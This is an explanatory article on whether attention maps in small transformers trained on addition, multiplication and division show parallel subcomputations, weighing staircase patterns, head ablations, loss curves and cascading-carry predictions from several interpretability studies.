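# Attention maps as evidence for parallel subcomputations in transformer arithmetic

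## What is an attention map, and what would parallel computation look like in one?

A transformer is a neural network that predicts the next symbol in a sequence. Today's large language models are transformers, and researchers also train very small ones on a single task, such as addition, because small networks are easier to analyze. An attention map is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 recorded from one step inside a transformer. Each number shows how strongly one position in the sequence draws on itself or on an earlier position. In models trained on arithmetic, the largest numbers often fall on just those digits that a person would combine, and several studies have concluded from this that the network splits a calculation into parts and does them in parallel. Judging that conclusion requires knowing exactly what the numbers measure and which of several meanings of "parallel" applies.

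### How a transformer produces an answer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, the units of a fixed vocabulary. Small arithmetic models usually have one token per character, so 57+68=125 is nine tokens long, and each token has a position, from 1 (the first 5) to 9 (the last 5). The network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. For example, *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used vectors of 384 numbers in a network with six layers and about 10.6 million parameters.

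From there on, each position has a running vector, its residual stream, which passes through the layers. Each layer contains several attention heads followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block). Only the heads copy information between positions; the MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all previous layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at each position into one score per token of the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

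In models of this kind, a causal mask lets each position use information from itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. The model generates an answer one token at a time. Given 57+68=, the network runs once through all its layers (a forward pass) and predicts 1 from the vector at the "=" position. The 1 becomes a new token in the sequence, and the network runs again, predicting 2 from the position of the 1. A third run predicts 5. During training, the whole line, including the answer, is present from the start, so a single forward pass produces the predictions at all positions at once, and the mask prevents each position from using the digit it has to predict.

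### The attention formula

For a given head, the attention map is the matrix

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + \text{mask}\right)$$

The head multiplies the residual-stream vector at each position by one learned matrix to get a query and by another to get a key. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a query as the information a position seeks and a key as the information it offers. Q holds the queries, one row per position, and K holds the keys. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is large where the two match. Dot products tend to grow with d, the number of entries in a query or key vector. Very large ones would push the softmax into a region where training barely changes anything, so the head divides them by the square root of d.

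The mask is a matrix with 0 where the row's position can attend to the column's position, and minus infinity where the column's position is later in the sequence. Softmax exponentiates each entry and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row. Each row of A therefore contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The masked entries become exactly 0, so these models' maps are triangular.

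What the head then adds to the residual stream at position t is

$$\mathrm{out}_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{tj}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here x_j is the residual-stream vector at position j as the head receives it, and A_tj is the weight in row t and column j. The learned matrix W_V extracts something from x_j, and W_O writes the result into the residual stream at t. Their product is the value-output map: it determines what the head copies from a position once it attends there. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads together, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. (Both formulas simplify a little. They set aside normalisation, a rescaling of each vector, and some ways of encoding position.)

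An attention map shows only A, the weights that determine which positions a head reads from. Elhage and colleagues stress that this choice is completely separable from the choice of what to copy. Suppose a row puts weight 0.5 on the digit 5 and 0.5 on the digit 6. If the value-output map writes each digit's value along some direction in the residual stream, the head adds 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 5.5, half of the column's sum. If it instead writes 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, the head adds 0.5, and the attention map is the same. A head with fixed attention weights can only do this kind of weighted adding. Getting from 11 to "write 1, carry 1" takes a nonlinear step, which has to come from the MLP or from the way the attention weights change with the digits.

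### Reading a map of 57 + 68 = 125

Each row of the map represents the position doing the reading, and each column represents a position being read. A row is labelled with the token at its position, but the computation in that row predicts the next token. So the digit 1 comes from the "=" row, the digit 2 from the row labelled 1, and the final 5 from the row labelled 2. The last row, labelled 5, contributes nothing to the answer. It is easy to miss this offset and attribute a pattern to the wrong digit. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, checked the offset by disabling one row at a time in a model that adds five-digit numbers, and found that each answer digit depended on the row just before it appeared.

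Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has two heads with most of their weight in these places:

| Row | Digit it predicts | Head A reads | Head B reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| = | 1 (hundreds) | 5 and 6 | no operand digits |
| 1 | 2 (tens) | 7 and 8 | 5 and 6 |
| 2 | 5 (units) | no operand digits | 7 and 8 |

In both maps, the two bright cells move one column to the right with each row. With longer numbers they would form two diagonals, one for each operand, which is the staircase pattern that recurs in published work on addition. The arithmetic suggests that Head A reads the pair of digits that determines whether a carry comes in (5 + 6 is over 9, so the hundreds digit is 1; 7 + 8 is over 9, so the tens column gets an extra 1), while Head B reads the pair in the answer digit's own column. However, the maps contain only positions and weights, and the labels "carry" and "sum" come from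 a reader who knows how to add.

The two heads would also fail on some questions. In 47 + 58 = 105, the tens digits add up to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units produce a carry, but in the "=" row Head A does not attend to the units. A carry that passes through several columns, as in 445 + 555 = 1000, is called a cascading carry, and it can make the highest digit of the answer depend on the lowest digits of the operands.

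### Ordinary and reversed order

How many digits a row must attend to depends on the order in which the model writes its answer. Ordinary order starts with the highest place, as in 128+367=495, while reversed order starts with the units, so the same sum is written 128+367=594. Lee and colleagues prove that any procedure for ordinary order needs access to all the digits of both operands from the first digit it produces. For reversed order, there is a procedure that at each step needs only the two operand digits in the current column and the carry from the previous column.

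On three-digit addition with answers in ordinary order, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85 per cent, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers, the same network went from failure to perfect addition somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Reversing the answer also changes which digit each row of the attention map produces. In 57+68=521, the "=" row produces the units digit, and a staircase would start at 7 and 8 and move left.

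A model trained to write its answers in reverse doesn't necessarily learn the units digit first. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained to add four numbers learned the highest places first, whether the answers were in ordinary or reversed order. Reversing the digits of the operands as well did not change this pattern. The order in which a model writes digits is separate from the order in which it learns them and the order in which it computes them inside a forward pass.

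### What "parallel" can mean

Several heads in one layer can work in parallel at the same position. In the row labelled 1 above, Head A and Head B both start from the same residual stream, and neither can use the other's output, because the layer adds both outputs to the stream only after the heads have run. The MLP can then combine them. On the maps, this would appear as different bright columns in the same row for different heads of the layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads in the same layer run in parallel in every transformer by construction, so a study has to test whether they do different parts of the task.

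Several positions can also work at once. A layer processes the whole sequence together, so the position of the 6 could collect the 5 and form the tens sum while the position of the 8 collects the 7 and forms the units sum. In the next layer, the "=" position could read both results. The attention maps would then show bright cells in rows *above* the "=" row in an early layer, and an "=" row with its weight on the positions of the 6 and the 8 in a later layer. A one-layer model cannot work this way, because what a position computes can reach later positions only as a generated token. Quirke and Barez studied a one-layer network, so the useful work for each digit has to fit into one row.

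"Parallel" has a different meaning when it describes separate streams for separate answer digits. Quirke and Barez describe their model as splitting addition into parallel streams, one per digit, and in their pseudocode the loop that produces the digits retains nothing from one digit to the next. These streams are parallel in the sense that no digit needs the result of another. They don't run simultaneously during generation, when the model computes the "=" row first, then the row of the 1, then the row of the 2. In training, the full line is present and the rows do run at the same time. In a map, independence would appear as answer rows that are bright at operand columns and dark at the columns of earlier answer digits.

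In serial computation, by contrast, one step needs the result of another. A transformer can do this in two ways. The first is through its layers, since a later layer can use what an earlier one has written. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found such a sequence in two-layer addition models: the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column, the second layer's attention determines which columns need a carry, and the final MLP applies it. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) notes that information can take at most as many steps in a forward pass as the network has layers. The second way is through generated tokens. Each new token is fed back into the first layer, so a model that writes out its intermediate results before the answer gets one more full pass for every token it writes.

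Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the contrast. They break a network down into elementary operations and look for the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. With one processor per operation, the length of that chain determines the running time, regardless of how many other operations run in parallel. For Google's language model Gemma 3 27B, their upper bound for a single forward pass is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T operations, where T is the length of the text in tokens. Doubling the length of the text doubles the number of positions that can be processed in parallel but adds only 20 operations to the bound.

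Any transformer with more than one layer does some work in parallel and some serially. A claim about parallel subcomputations in arithmetic is therefore interesting only if it specifies which parts of the sum are computed in parallel and which serially.

### Reading, computing and ordering

Interpretations of arithmetic maps tend to conflate three claims. In the row labelled 1, for example, the weights on 5, 7, 6 and 8 are large. The first claim is that the heads in this row read from those four positions, and the map is direct evidence about this. The second is that the network adds 5 and 6 and works out a carry from 7 and 8. The map doesn't establish this, because a network that had memorised the answer for the pair 57 and 68 could have the same large weights. The third is about order, that the network computes the column sum and the carry in parallel, with neither depending on the other's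 result. This could be false even if the other two claims were true.

To assess the claims about computation and order, researchers have to examine the network's internals. They usually look for a circuit, meaning the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour, along with the role of each. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that people who present a circuit typically do not claim it is the smallest one.

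Ablation replaces a component's output with a neutral value to see what the model can no longer do. The value may be zero, but Heimersheim and Nanda consider the component's average output over many inputs slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside the network.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one the same network produced for a different input, to test whether the output changes as predicted. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), a swap that changed only the deciding carry flipped only the answer digit that depended on it, and control swaps that left the carry unchanged did not flip that digit.

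A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity, such as the carry from the units column, from one of a network's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the quantity can be recovered from that vector, but the network may not use it.

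## How did staircase patterns lead to the claim that transformers compute digits in parallel?

The claim began with an addition model that Quirke and Barez presented in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A second group, based mainly in Hong Kong, then found similar patterns in multiplication. Both groups saw diagonal stripes in the attention maps, labeled each stripe with an arithmetic operation, and tested the labels by tracking the training loss and disabling heads. They have good evidence that the heads read particular digits, but much weaker evidence about what each head computes from those digits.

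### The double staircase in addition

Quirke and Barez trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. It writes the six-digit answer from left to right, and a full line such as 54321+77779=132100 has 18 tokens. The network was trained on fewer than two million of the 10 billion possible questions, too few to learn the task by memorising answers.

From the "=" row on, each head puts most of its attention on one pair of digits, one from each operand, and this attention shifts one column to the right with each new row. Quirke and Barez call this pattern a double staircase. The heads are offset from one another by one token, so together they cover three neighbouring columns in a typical row. Networks for 10-digit and 15-digit addition had the same pattern.

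Quirke and Barez described what happens to these digits using a list of operations on digit pairs. Base Add gives the last digit of the pair's sum. Make Carry 1 indicates whether the sum is 10 or more. Make Sum 9 indicates whether it is exactly 9, in which case the column passes on any carry from its right. Calculating the hundreds digit of 54321+77779 uses all three. The units (1 and 9) produce a carry, and the tens (2 and 7) add up to 9 and pass it on. The hundreds (3 and 7) add up to 10, which ends in 0, and adding the carry makes the answer digit 1.

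In their account, each of the three heads handles one of these columns. The MLP then looks up the combined result in a memorised table with 60 entries, one for each combination of 2 outcomes for the rightmost column (carry or no carry), 3 for the middle one (carry, sum of 9, or neither) and 10 for the answer digit's own column.

Quirke and Barez acknowledge that the attention pattern does not make clear what each head calculates or how the heads work together. They say of the lookup table, "We haven't proven this experimentally." They also did not work out how the network produces the first two answer digits, which it learned faster than their account of the middle digits would suggest.

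### The same pattern in multiplication

In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a one-layer network that multiplies a five-digit number by a single digit. Their subtasks are Base Multiply (the product of two digits), Carry, and a combined operation for columns that both receive a carry and produce one. The maps again contained staircases. When the network wrote its answer in ordinary order, the heads attended to the digits of the five-digit number from left to right. With the answer reversed, they attended from right to left, and one head attended mainly to answer digits that the network had already written.

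Qiu and colleagues concluded that transformers break multiplication into parallel subtasks handled by different heads. Their first paper describes the head ablations without giving numerical results. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended version, reports those results and also covers addition and division.

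Put as an argument, the reasoning in both lines of work runs roughly as follows:

1. Arithmetic on long numbers consists of certain subtasks on pairs of digits.
2. Each head reads the digits that one of the subtasks needs.
3. The network masters questions with different subtasks at different times, so it learns the subtasks separately.
4. Disabling a head does most damage to one subtask, so the head performs that subtask.
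5. The heads work side by side and the answer digits do not depend on each other, so the network computes the parts in parallel.

### Subtasks from human arithmetic

Both groups settled on their subtasks before they interpreted the heads. Qiu and colleagues say their subtasks mirror the way people multiply. Quirke and Barez make the stronger claim that their framework describes what any algorithm must do to add correctly.

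That claim is too strong. A blog post, *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, describes a hand-built network that adds in ordinary order without computing a carry for any column. Its attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one digit to the next, so the weighted sum of an operand's digits is proportional to the operand. The network keeps a running total of both operands, subtracts the answer digits it has already written, and picks the largest digit that still fits. The builder doubts that a network could learn this design, which has two layers and relies on unusually precise arithmetic, but it does add correctly without Make Carry 1.

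The subtasks are also hard to assign to heads, because a head with fixed attention weights can only add up what it copies. When the model multiplies 7 by 2, such a head can add information about the 7 to information about the 2, but the MLP has to do the multiplication. Likewise, the head can output a column's sum, which has 19 possible values, but cannot convert it into "carry" or "no carry". Quirke and Barez's table has only 60 entries because they assume that the heads have already done this conversion. The maps are equally compatible with heads that only copy the digits and an MLP that does all the arithmetic.

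### Choosing the number of heads

Quirke and Barez also trained networks with two and four heads. With two, a single head attended to several pairs of digits in the same row. With four, two of the staircases overlapped perfectly, yet disabling either of these heads raised the loss, so the two seemed to share one job. Quirke and Barez settled on three heads because the resulting maps were the easiest to interpret. Qiu and colleagues also chose the number that gave the clearest separation of tasks, and they report how accurate the other networks were:

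| Heads | Addition | Multiplication by one digit, ordinary order | Multiplication by one digit, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 66.2% | 83.6% |
| 2 | 98.7% | 85.3% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89.8% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 90.1% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 91.2% | 99.9% |

The network with one head gets 89.1 per cent of additions right. A network that could do Base Add but not carries would be right only when no column produces a carry, which happens in about 5 per cent of random five-digit additions (0.55⁵). So the single head must supply the information for both Base Add and carries. Two more heads help, but the task does not require a separate head for each subtask.

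Much smaller networks also support this point. Papailiopoulos keeps a public leaderboard of the smallest transformers that can add two ten-digit numbers, and its top trained entries have one layer and one head. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) describes one with 57 parameters that got all 10,010 test additions right, and says the most important architectural change in developing it was replacing two narrow heads with one wider head. These networks have an easier task in one respect, because the leaderboard allows reversed digits and Zarechnev's network writes the units first.

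Qiu and colleagues use the clearest specimen to draw a conclusion about how transformers in general do arithmetic, which is less reasonable than using it to understand one network. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gives an example of what such a selection can leave out. It compares two four-layer networks trained to add two-digit numbers, one trained normally and the other with a penalty that pushed it to use few attention connections. Both added correctly. The network with the penalty had a tidy map in which answer digits attended to the matching operand digits, while attention in the normal network was widely dispersed.

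### What the loss curves sort

Both groups divided the training questions into those without carries, those with a carry, and those in which a column passes a carry on. The loss fell first on questions without carries. Quirke and Barez took the lag between the curves as support for the view that the network has separate mechanisms for Base Add and for carries. They also found that each answer digit had its own loss curve.

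However, the sorting separates types of question, not parts of the network. A network that added the digits in each column but ignored carries would be right whenever no carry came in and off by one whenever a carry did, so the curves would separate before the network had any carry mechanism. If the same components then gradually learned to use the neighbouring column, the second curve would fall too, without there ever being two mechanisms. The frequency of each type of question probably also affects the curves. In Quirke and Barez's training data, 61 per cent of questions needed only Base Add, 33 per cent also needed a carry, and 6 per cent needed a column to pass a carry on.

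The differences between answer digits have a similar explanation. In five-digit addition, the first digit of the answer can only be 0 or 1, and the last digit never receives a carry, so both are easier to learn whatever mechanism the model uses.

Attention can also change before the loss falls, so a researcher who has only the loss curve may date the change too late. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer, one-head network to add neighbouring numbers in a list, and measured how much of its attention went to the correct positions. Between training steps 50 and 150, that share rose noticeably while the loss hardly changed.

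### What the ablation numbers mean

Disabling heads is a better test, because it changes the network itself. Quirke and Barez replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and measured the loss on questions without carries. For two of the heads the loss rose only from 0.05 to 0.08. For the third it rose to 3.7. (A table in their appendix has 0.016, 0.062 and 4.712, with the highest value for the middle head in its numbering. The figures differ, but in both sets a single head stands out.)

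This is good evidence that one head supplies what the network needs for Base Add. It doesn't show that the other two heads compute carries, since the questions contained none. Quirke and Barez used an automated ablation search on a second network to locate the carry subtasks as well, but the search could not identify the purpose of some components.

Qiu and colleagues ran the fuller test, on the multiplication network that writes its answer in reversed order. They replaced each head's output with its average over the whole dataset and measured the loss on questions that represent each subtask. The percentages in brackets are conversions of their figures into the typical probability that the network gave to the correct digit:

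| Questions | No head disabled | Head 0 disabled | Head 1 disabled | Head 2 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base Multiply | 0.000 | 0.315 (73%) | 0.632 (53%) | 5.552 (0.4%) |
| Carry | 0.001 | 7.846 (0.04%) | 0.979 (38%) | 1.258 (28%) |
| Carry received and sent on | 0.002 | 0.784 (46%) | 6.161 (0.2%) | 1.116 (33%) |

The conversion assumes that the loss is the average, per digit, of −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct digit. An average loss of L then corresponds to a geometric mean probability of e^(−L). A network that assigned each of the ten digits the same probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.303.

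All the large effects are worse than blind guessing, which would give the correct digit a probability of 10 per cent. With head 0 disabled, the network typically gives the correct digit in carry questions a probability of 0.04 per cent. Even the loss of 3.7 in Quirke and Barez's network corresponds to only 2.5 per cent. These networks were confidently wrong, because the loss would have stayed at or below the level of guessing if ablation had merely removed information and the network had hedged between the possible digits.

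Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain how this can happen. Replacing a component's output can delete information about the question, but it can also feed the rest of the network misleading information, which they call spoofing. An average over many questions may resemble the signal for a definite digit, or it may be a combination of signals that the MLP never received in training. To reduce this effect, they search for the constant that does the least damage. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences that it has to complete with the right name. For the median component, the best constant raised the loss only 33 per cent as much as the average did. There is no reason to expect the same ratio in an arithmetic network. But the best constant can never do more damage than the average, so the large figures for the arithmetic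 networks are upper limits on how much the lost information mattered.

Qiu and colleagues call the other effects minor. That description fits Quirke and Barez's network, where a loss of 0.08 still corresponds to a 92 per cent probability for the correct digit. In the multiplication network, however, these effects lower the typical probability from almost 100 per cent to between 73 and 28 per cent. The averages also don't show how the loss is spread across digits. An average of 0.315 could mean a small loss on every digit, or a loss of 5 on about 6 per cent of the digits and almost none on the rest.

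Head 2's role is especially hard to reconcile with a strict division of labour between heads. When a column receives a carry and sends one on, the answer still depends on the product of that column's digits. If only head 2 supplied this product, disabling it should do about as much harm there as on the Base Multiply questions. But the loss is 1.116 there and 5.552 on Base Multiply. Some information about the product probably reaches the MLP through other heads, though part of the gap could also arise because the average that replaces head 2's output disrupts the MLP more on Base Multiply questions.

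The table supports specialisation by degree. For each subtask, disabling one head does more than five times as much damage as disabling either of the others, and that head is different for each subtask. This pattern would be surprising if the heads were interchangeable, but it does not establish Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that each head has a distinct, well-defined function. The table also does not show that every head contributes information to every subtask, because some of the smaller effects may be spoofing too, caused by misleading averages.

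### Whether the digits depend on each other

The heads of a one-layer network run in parallel by construction, so the claim needs evidence only that the answer digits are computed independently. For addition in ordinary order, the attention map provides much of that evidence. The heads can read only the original tokens, and in Quirke and Barez's maps the bright cells lie on the operands, not on earlier answer digits. However, the previous answer digit could still influence the next one by a route that no attention map can show. The token at each row's position is the answer digit the network has just written, and it reaches the MLP through the residual stream without passing through attention.

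The design of the test may explain why Quirke and Barez's row ablations also seem to support separate streams. When they disabled the row that predicts the second answer digit, for instance, 97 test questions had only that digit wrong, and no other combination of wrong digits occurred more than 7 times. In a one-layer network, a row can affect later rows only through the digit it writes. If the correct digits are already in place, as they are in training, disabling a row can spoil only the digit that row predicts. An informative test would make the network continue from its own wrong digit.

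The same limit explains why the network does not start computing the carries before the "=" row, although Quirke and Barez describe this as feasible.

In reversed order, the digits do depend on each other. In 57257×2=415411, for example, the correct product, 114514, is written backwards. To produce the third digit, the hundreds, the network needs the carry from the tens column. The tens product is 5×2 = 10, but the network has written 1 for the tens rather than 0, so the units must have carried 1. The tens column therefore totals 11 and carries 1, which makes the hundreds digit 2×2+1 = 5. The network can work out any carry from the previous column's input and answer digits, however many earlier columns also carried. Qiu and colleagues likewise attribute the higher accuracy in reversed order (99.8 per cent with three heads, against 89.8 per cent) to the use of digits already written.

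This is serial computation, because one digit depends on another. Qiu and colleagues ran their ablations on this same network, so their most detailed evidence for parallel subtasks concerns heads that do different parts of the work on a single digit, while the network computes the digits one after another. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an extreme case, a five-parameter adder that an AI agent designed by reasoning from the rules of the leaderboard challenge. The adder has one attention layer and two heads, and it computes carries only by reading back its own output.

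### The prediction about cascading carries

The best argument for inferring mechanisms from staircase maps is that a prediction based on them came true. If the heads in Quirke and Barez's network cover only three neighbouring columns in each row, the network should manage short carries and fail on long ones. In 45+55=100, the row that predicts the 1 covers the hundreds, tens and units, including the carry from 5+5. In 445+555=1000, the row that predicts the 1 covers only the thousands, hundreds and tens. The hundreds and tens each add up to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which that row doesn't cover. Quirke and Barez found low loss on the short cases and high loss on the long ones. Too little training on long carries is an unlikely explanation, because they had added extra examples of cascading carries to the training data.

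The error rate also fits a network with a reach of three columns, meaning that it computes each digit from that digit's own column and the two to its right. Such a network gets a middle digit wrong when the two columns to its right both add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right. Ten of the 100 possible digit pairs add up to 9, so the probability of this is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. Two or three digits of a five-digit addition can fail this way, so the network should get roughly 1 per cent of random questions wrong. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, a follow-up on multi-layer networks that do solve long cascades, reports 99 per cent accuracy for the one-layer network. With a reach of only two columns, it would have failed on about 17 per cent of questions.

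This confirms only the claim about reading, because any method restricted to the same three columns would fail on the same questions, whether the heads compute carries or only fetch digits for the MLP. Separating these possibilities would require predicting the particular wrong answers, which Quirke and Barez's pseudocode matches less well. For 555+446, the pseudocode produces 0001 instead of the correct 1001. The follow-up gives the network's answer as 0901, which a rule that reaches only two columns would produce, although that answer may be only an illustration.

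Qiu and colleagues extend the explanation to multiplication, where cascades are more common because a carry can be as large as 8. In 47134×9=424206, the 3 carried from the units turns the 27 in the tens column into 30, which changes the next carry from 2 to 3. They argue that their network fails with digits in ordinary order because it covers three digits, while a cascade needs at least four. But increasing the number of heads from three to six, enough to cover all five digits, only raises accuracy from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. They observe that the extra heads duplicate other heads, so the number of heads alone doesn't limit accuracy.

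Their addition results are harder to explain. They say that their three-head network also covers only three adjacent columns and therefore cannot handle cascading carries. Such a network should make about a hundred mistakes on 10,000 random additions, but their reported accuracy of 99.9 per cent corresponds to about ten. This is probably because the heads draw on more columns than the bright cells suggest. In the hand-built adder, each column has a tenth of the weight of the one before it, so after three columns the cells would look almost empty on a map, even though the network uses them all.

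## What does it show when a model attends both to operands and to its own earlier results?

Long division relies on earlier results more than addition does. When it is done by hand, each digit of the quotient leaves a remainder that is needed to find the next digit. In the 2026 extension of their multiplication study, Qiu and colleagues trained small networks on divisions such as 16777216 ÷ 256 = 65536. A one-layer network that wrote the quotient directly after the question was right only 1.2 per cent of the time. When the training text also contained the intermediate steps, accuracy rose to 83.9 per cent. The attention map for division with written steps has large weights on the dividend, the divisor and the intermediate results of earlier lines. Qiu and colleagues take this to mean that the network breaks a difficult division into several simpler tasks, and they conclude overall that transformers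 split arithmetic into parallel streams.

If the network depends on its earlier results, it is working serially, because it can't start a line before finishing the one above. Any parallel work would have to happen within a line, among heads that read different digits at the same position.

### One line of long division

The written steps follow the school method. They begin with the first three digits of the dividend, 167 ÷ 256 = 0, 167, meaning 0 with remainder 167. The next digit, 7, comes down, which gives 1677 ÷ 256 = 6, 141. Then another 7 comes down, which gives 1417 ÷ 256 = 5, 137. After three more lines of this kind, the last line states the quotient, 65536. If r is the latest remainder and d is the digit that comes down, the new quotient digit q and the new remainder r′ are

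$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{10r + d}{256} \right\rfloor, \qquad r' = 10r + d - 256q$$

Each part of the line 1417 ÷ 256 = 5, 137 depends on something different:

| Part of the line | What determines it | Where the network can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 141 | the latest remainder | the end of the line above |
| 7 | the next unused digit of the dividend | the question |
| 256 | the divisor | the question or any earlier line |
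| 5 | how many times 256 goes into 1417 | the current line |
| 137 | 1417 − 5 × 256 | the current line |

An attention map can show which digit a head attends to. The dividend contains three 7s in a row, for example, so a head that attended to the wrong 7 would still produce the right text for this question, but the map would show the mistake. The map is much less useful for explaining how the model gets the digit 5, because many different calculations could start by reading 1417 and 256.

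### What the accuracy figures add

Qiu and colleagues tested written steps, extra layers and reversed answers, separately and in combination. The deeper network probably has 12 layers, because its 79.1 per cent on multiplication matches the figure in their first paper for 12 layers.

| Network | Division, ordinary order | Division, reversed | Multiplication, ordinary order | Multiplication, reversed |
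|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, answer only | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One layer, written steps | 83.9% | not reported | 80.2% | 99.6% |
| Deeper, answer only | 65.1% | 30.1% | 79.1% | 99.9% |
| Deeper, written steps | 100% | not reported | 99.3% | 100% |

Reversing the order of the answer's digits improves accuracy in multiplication, where carries move up from the units, and reduces it in division, where remainders move down from the highest place. In both cases, accuracy is higher when the digits already written contain information that the next digit needs. This is evidence that the deeper networks use those earlier digits, since a network that computed every digit from the operands alone would do the same calculations in either order.

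The accuracy for each digit gives reason not to assume that a network uses long division as taught in school. Without written steps, the one-layer network got the six quotient digits right in 98.7, 89.1, 45.8, 12.7, 10.5 and 90.5 per cent of cases, from the highest place down. In long division, the last digit should be the hardest because it depends on all the earlier remainders. Qiu and colleagues explain that the network can guess it from the last digits of the two operands. If the dividend ends in 4 and the divisor in 6, the quotient must end in 4 or 9, because 6 × 4 = 24 and 6 × 9 = 54. This works only if the division leaves no remainder, as in their examples. A head that attends to the last digits of the dividend and divisor could be contributing to long division or to this shortcut.

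### Who broke the task down?

The argument that the network must be solving long division as a series of smaller tasks rests on two observations. Each step needs the next digit of the dividend, the divisor and the previous remainder, and the network attends to all three. It also divides far better with written steps than without them.

Qiu and colleagues chose the smaller tasks, wrote them out in every training example and penalised the network for failing to reproduce them. Any network that learned this text would write 1677 ÷ 256 = 6, 141, whatever happened inside it. The network therefore didn't discover this series of lines, and the attention map isn't needed to establish that it produces them. How the network finds the next symbol within a line remains open.

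A head may also attend to an earlier line just to copy the divisor or the layout, since every line contains "÷ 256 =". Or it could read the 1677 and the 6 in the line above and recompute 1677 − 6 × 256, without using the remainder written next to them. A map would show both cases as attention to earlier results.

The bright cells are even weaker evidence if the network does not write the whole line itself. In the format that Qiu and colleagues list, the full question appears on the last line, after the steps. The causal mask hides later text, so the network could not know which digit to bring down next unless the question also appeared at the top or the left-hand side of each line, such as "1417 ÷ 256 =", was supplied. A supplied left-hand side already contains the remainder, so the network would only have to solve separate small divisions, without carrying a result from one line to the next.

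### Changing one remainder

Suppose the network does write whole lines. A researcher could stop it after 1677 ÷ 256 = 6, 141, change the 141 to 041, and let it continue. If it uses the written remainder, it will go on with 0417 ÷ 256 = 1, 161. If it recomputes the remainder from the operands, it will still write 1417 ÷ 256 = 5, 137. The two continuations stay apart until the end:

| | Recomputes the remainder | Uses the written 041 |
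|---|---|---|
| Third line | 1417 ÷ 256 = 5, 137 | 0417 ÷ 256 = 1, 161 |
| Fourth line | 1372 ÷ 256 = 5, 092 | 1612 ÷ 256 = 6, 076 |
| Fifth line | 0921 ÷ 256 = 3, 153 | 0761 ÷ 256 = 2, 249 |
| Sixth line | 1536 ÷ 256 = 6, 000 | 2496 ÷ 256 = 9, 192 |
| Quotient | 65536 | 61629 |

The altered text contains a false statement that was absent from the network's training data, which might cause errors. But the continuation in the right-hand column is ordinary long division, identical to what follows in 15777216 ÷ 256, where the remainder at this point really is 041. That problem differs from the original in one digit, so a researcher could first check that the network solves it correctly.

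The result could also be mixed. The network might copy 0417 into the next line but still write 5 as the quotient digit, which would mean that the changed remainder affected the text of the line but not the calculation. A network that recalculates the remainder from the line above would not be affected by the change to 041. Changing the 6 to a 5 instead would reveal the recalculation, because 1677 − 5 × 256 = 397, so the network's next line would begin with 3977.

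Qiu and colleagues report no test of this kind, but there is a fairly good indirect argument that the one-layer network uses the remainders it has already written. In one layer, a remainder computed at one position can reach later positions only as text. Otherwise the network has to recompute each remainder from the operands, and the one-layer network without written steps was close to guessing by the fourth quotient digit. With written steps, it got 83.9 per cent of whole answers right, which requires about 97 per cent accuracy per line if the six lines are equally hard and errors are independent. It would be surprising if a network of this size recomputed every remainder so reliably, but it is possible, because training on written steps also gives it practice at computing remainders.

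The argument doesn't apply to the deeper network, which gets 65.1 per cent of divisions right without writing any steps, so it must have some way of handling remainders internally. It could still use that method when it writes the steps out, and then we could only find out whether the written remainders affect its answers by editing them.

### Recovering a remainder from the last answer digit

Division by a single digit can be done without writing down remainders. Qiu and colleagues' one-layer network gets 99.8 per cent of these questions right with three heads, 86.2 per cent with two, and 31.7 per cent with one. The attention map of the three-head network shows each head attending to a different pair of digits. According to Qiu and colleagues, each pair consists of the divisor and one other digit: the current digit of the dividend, the previous digit of the dividend, or the previous digit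 of the quotient.

These digits are enough to reconstruct the remainder. In 131072 ÷ 4 = 32768, take the point where the network has written 32 and needs the 7. The previous dividend digit is 1, the previous quotient digit is 2, and 1 − 2 × 4 = −7. The true remainder differs from this number by a multiple of 10 and must lie between 0 and 3, so it is 3. The next digit of the dividend is 0, and 4 goes into 30 seven times. (The formula that Qiu and colleagues print applies the adjustment by multiples of 10 to the product rather than to the difference, and it gives −18 for this digit.)

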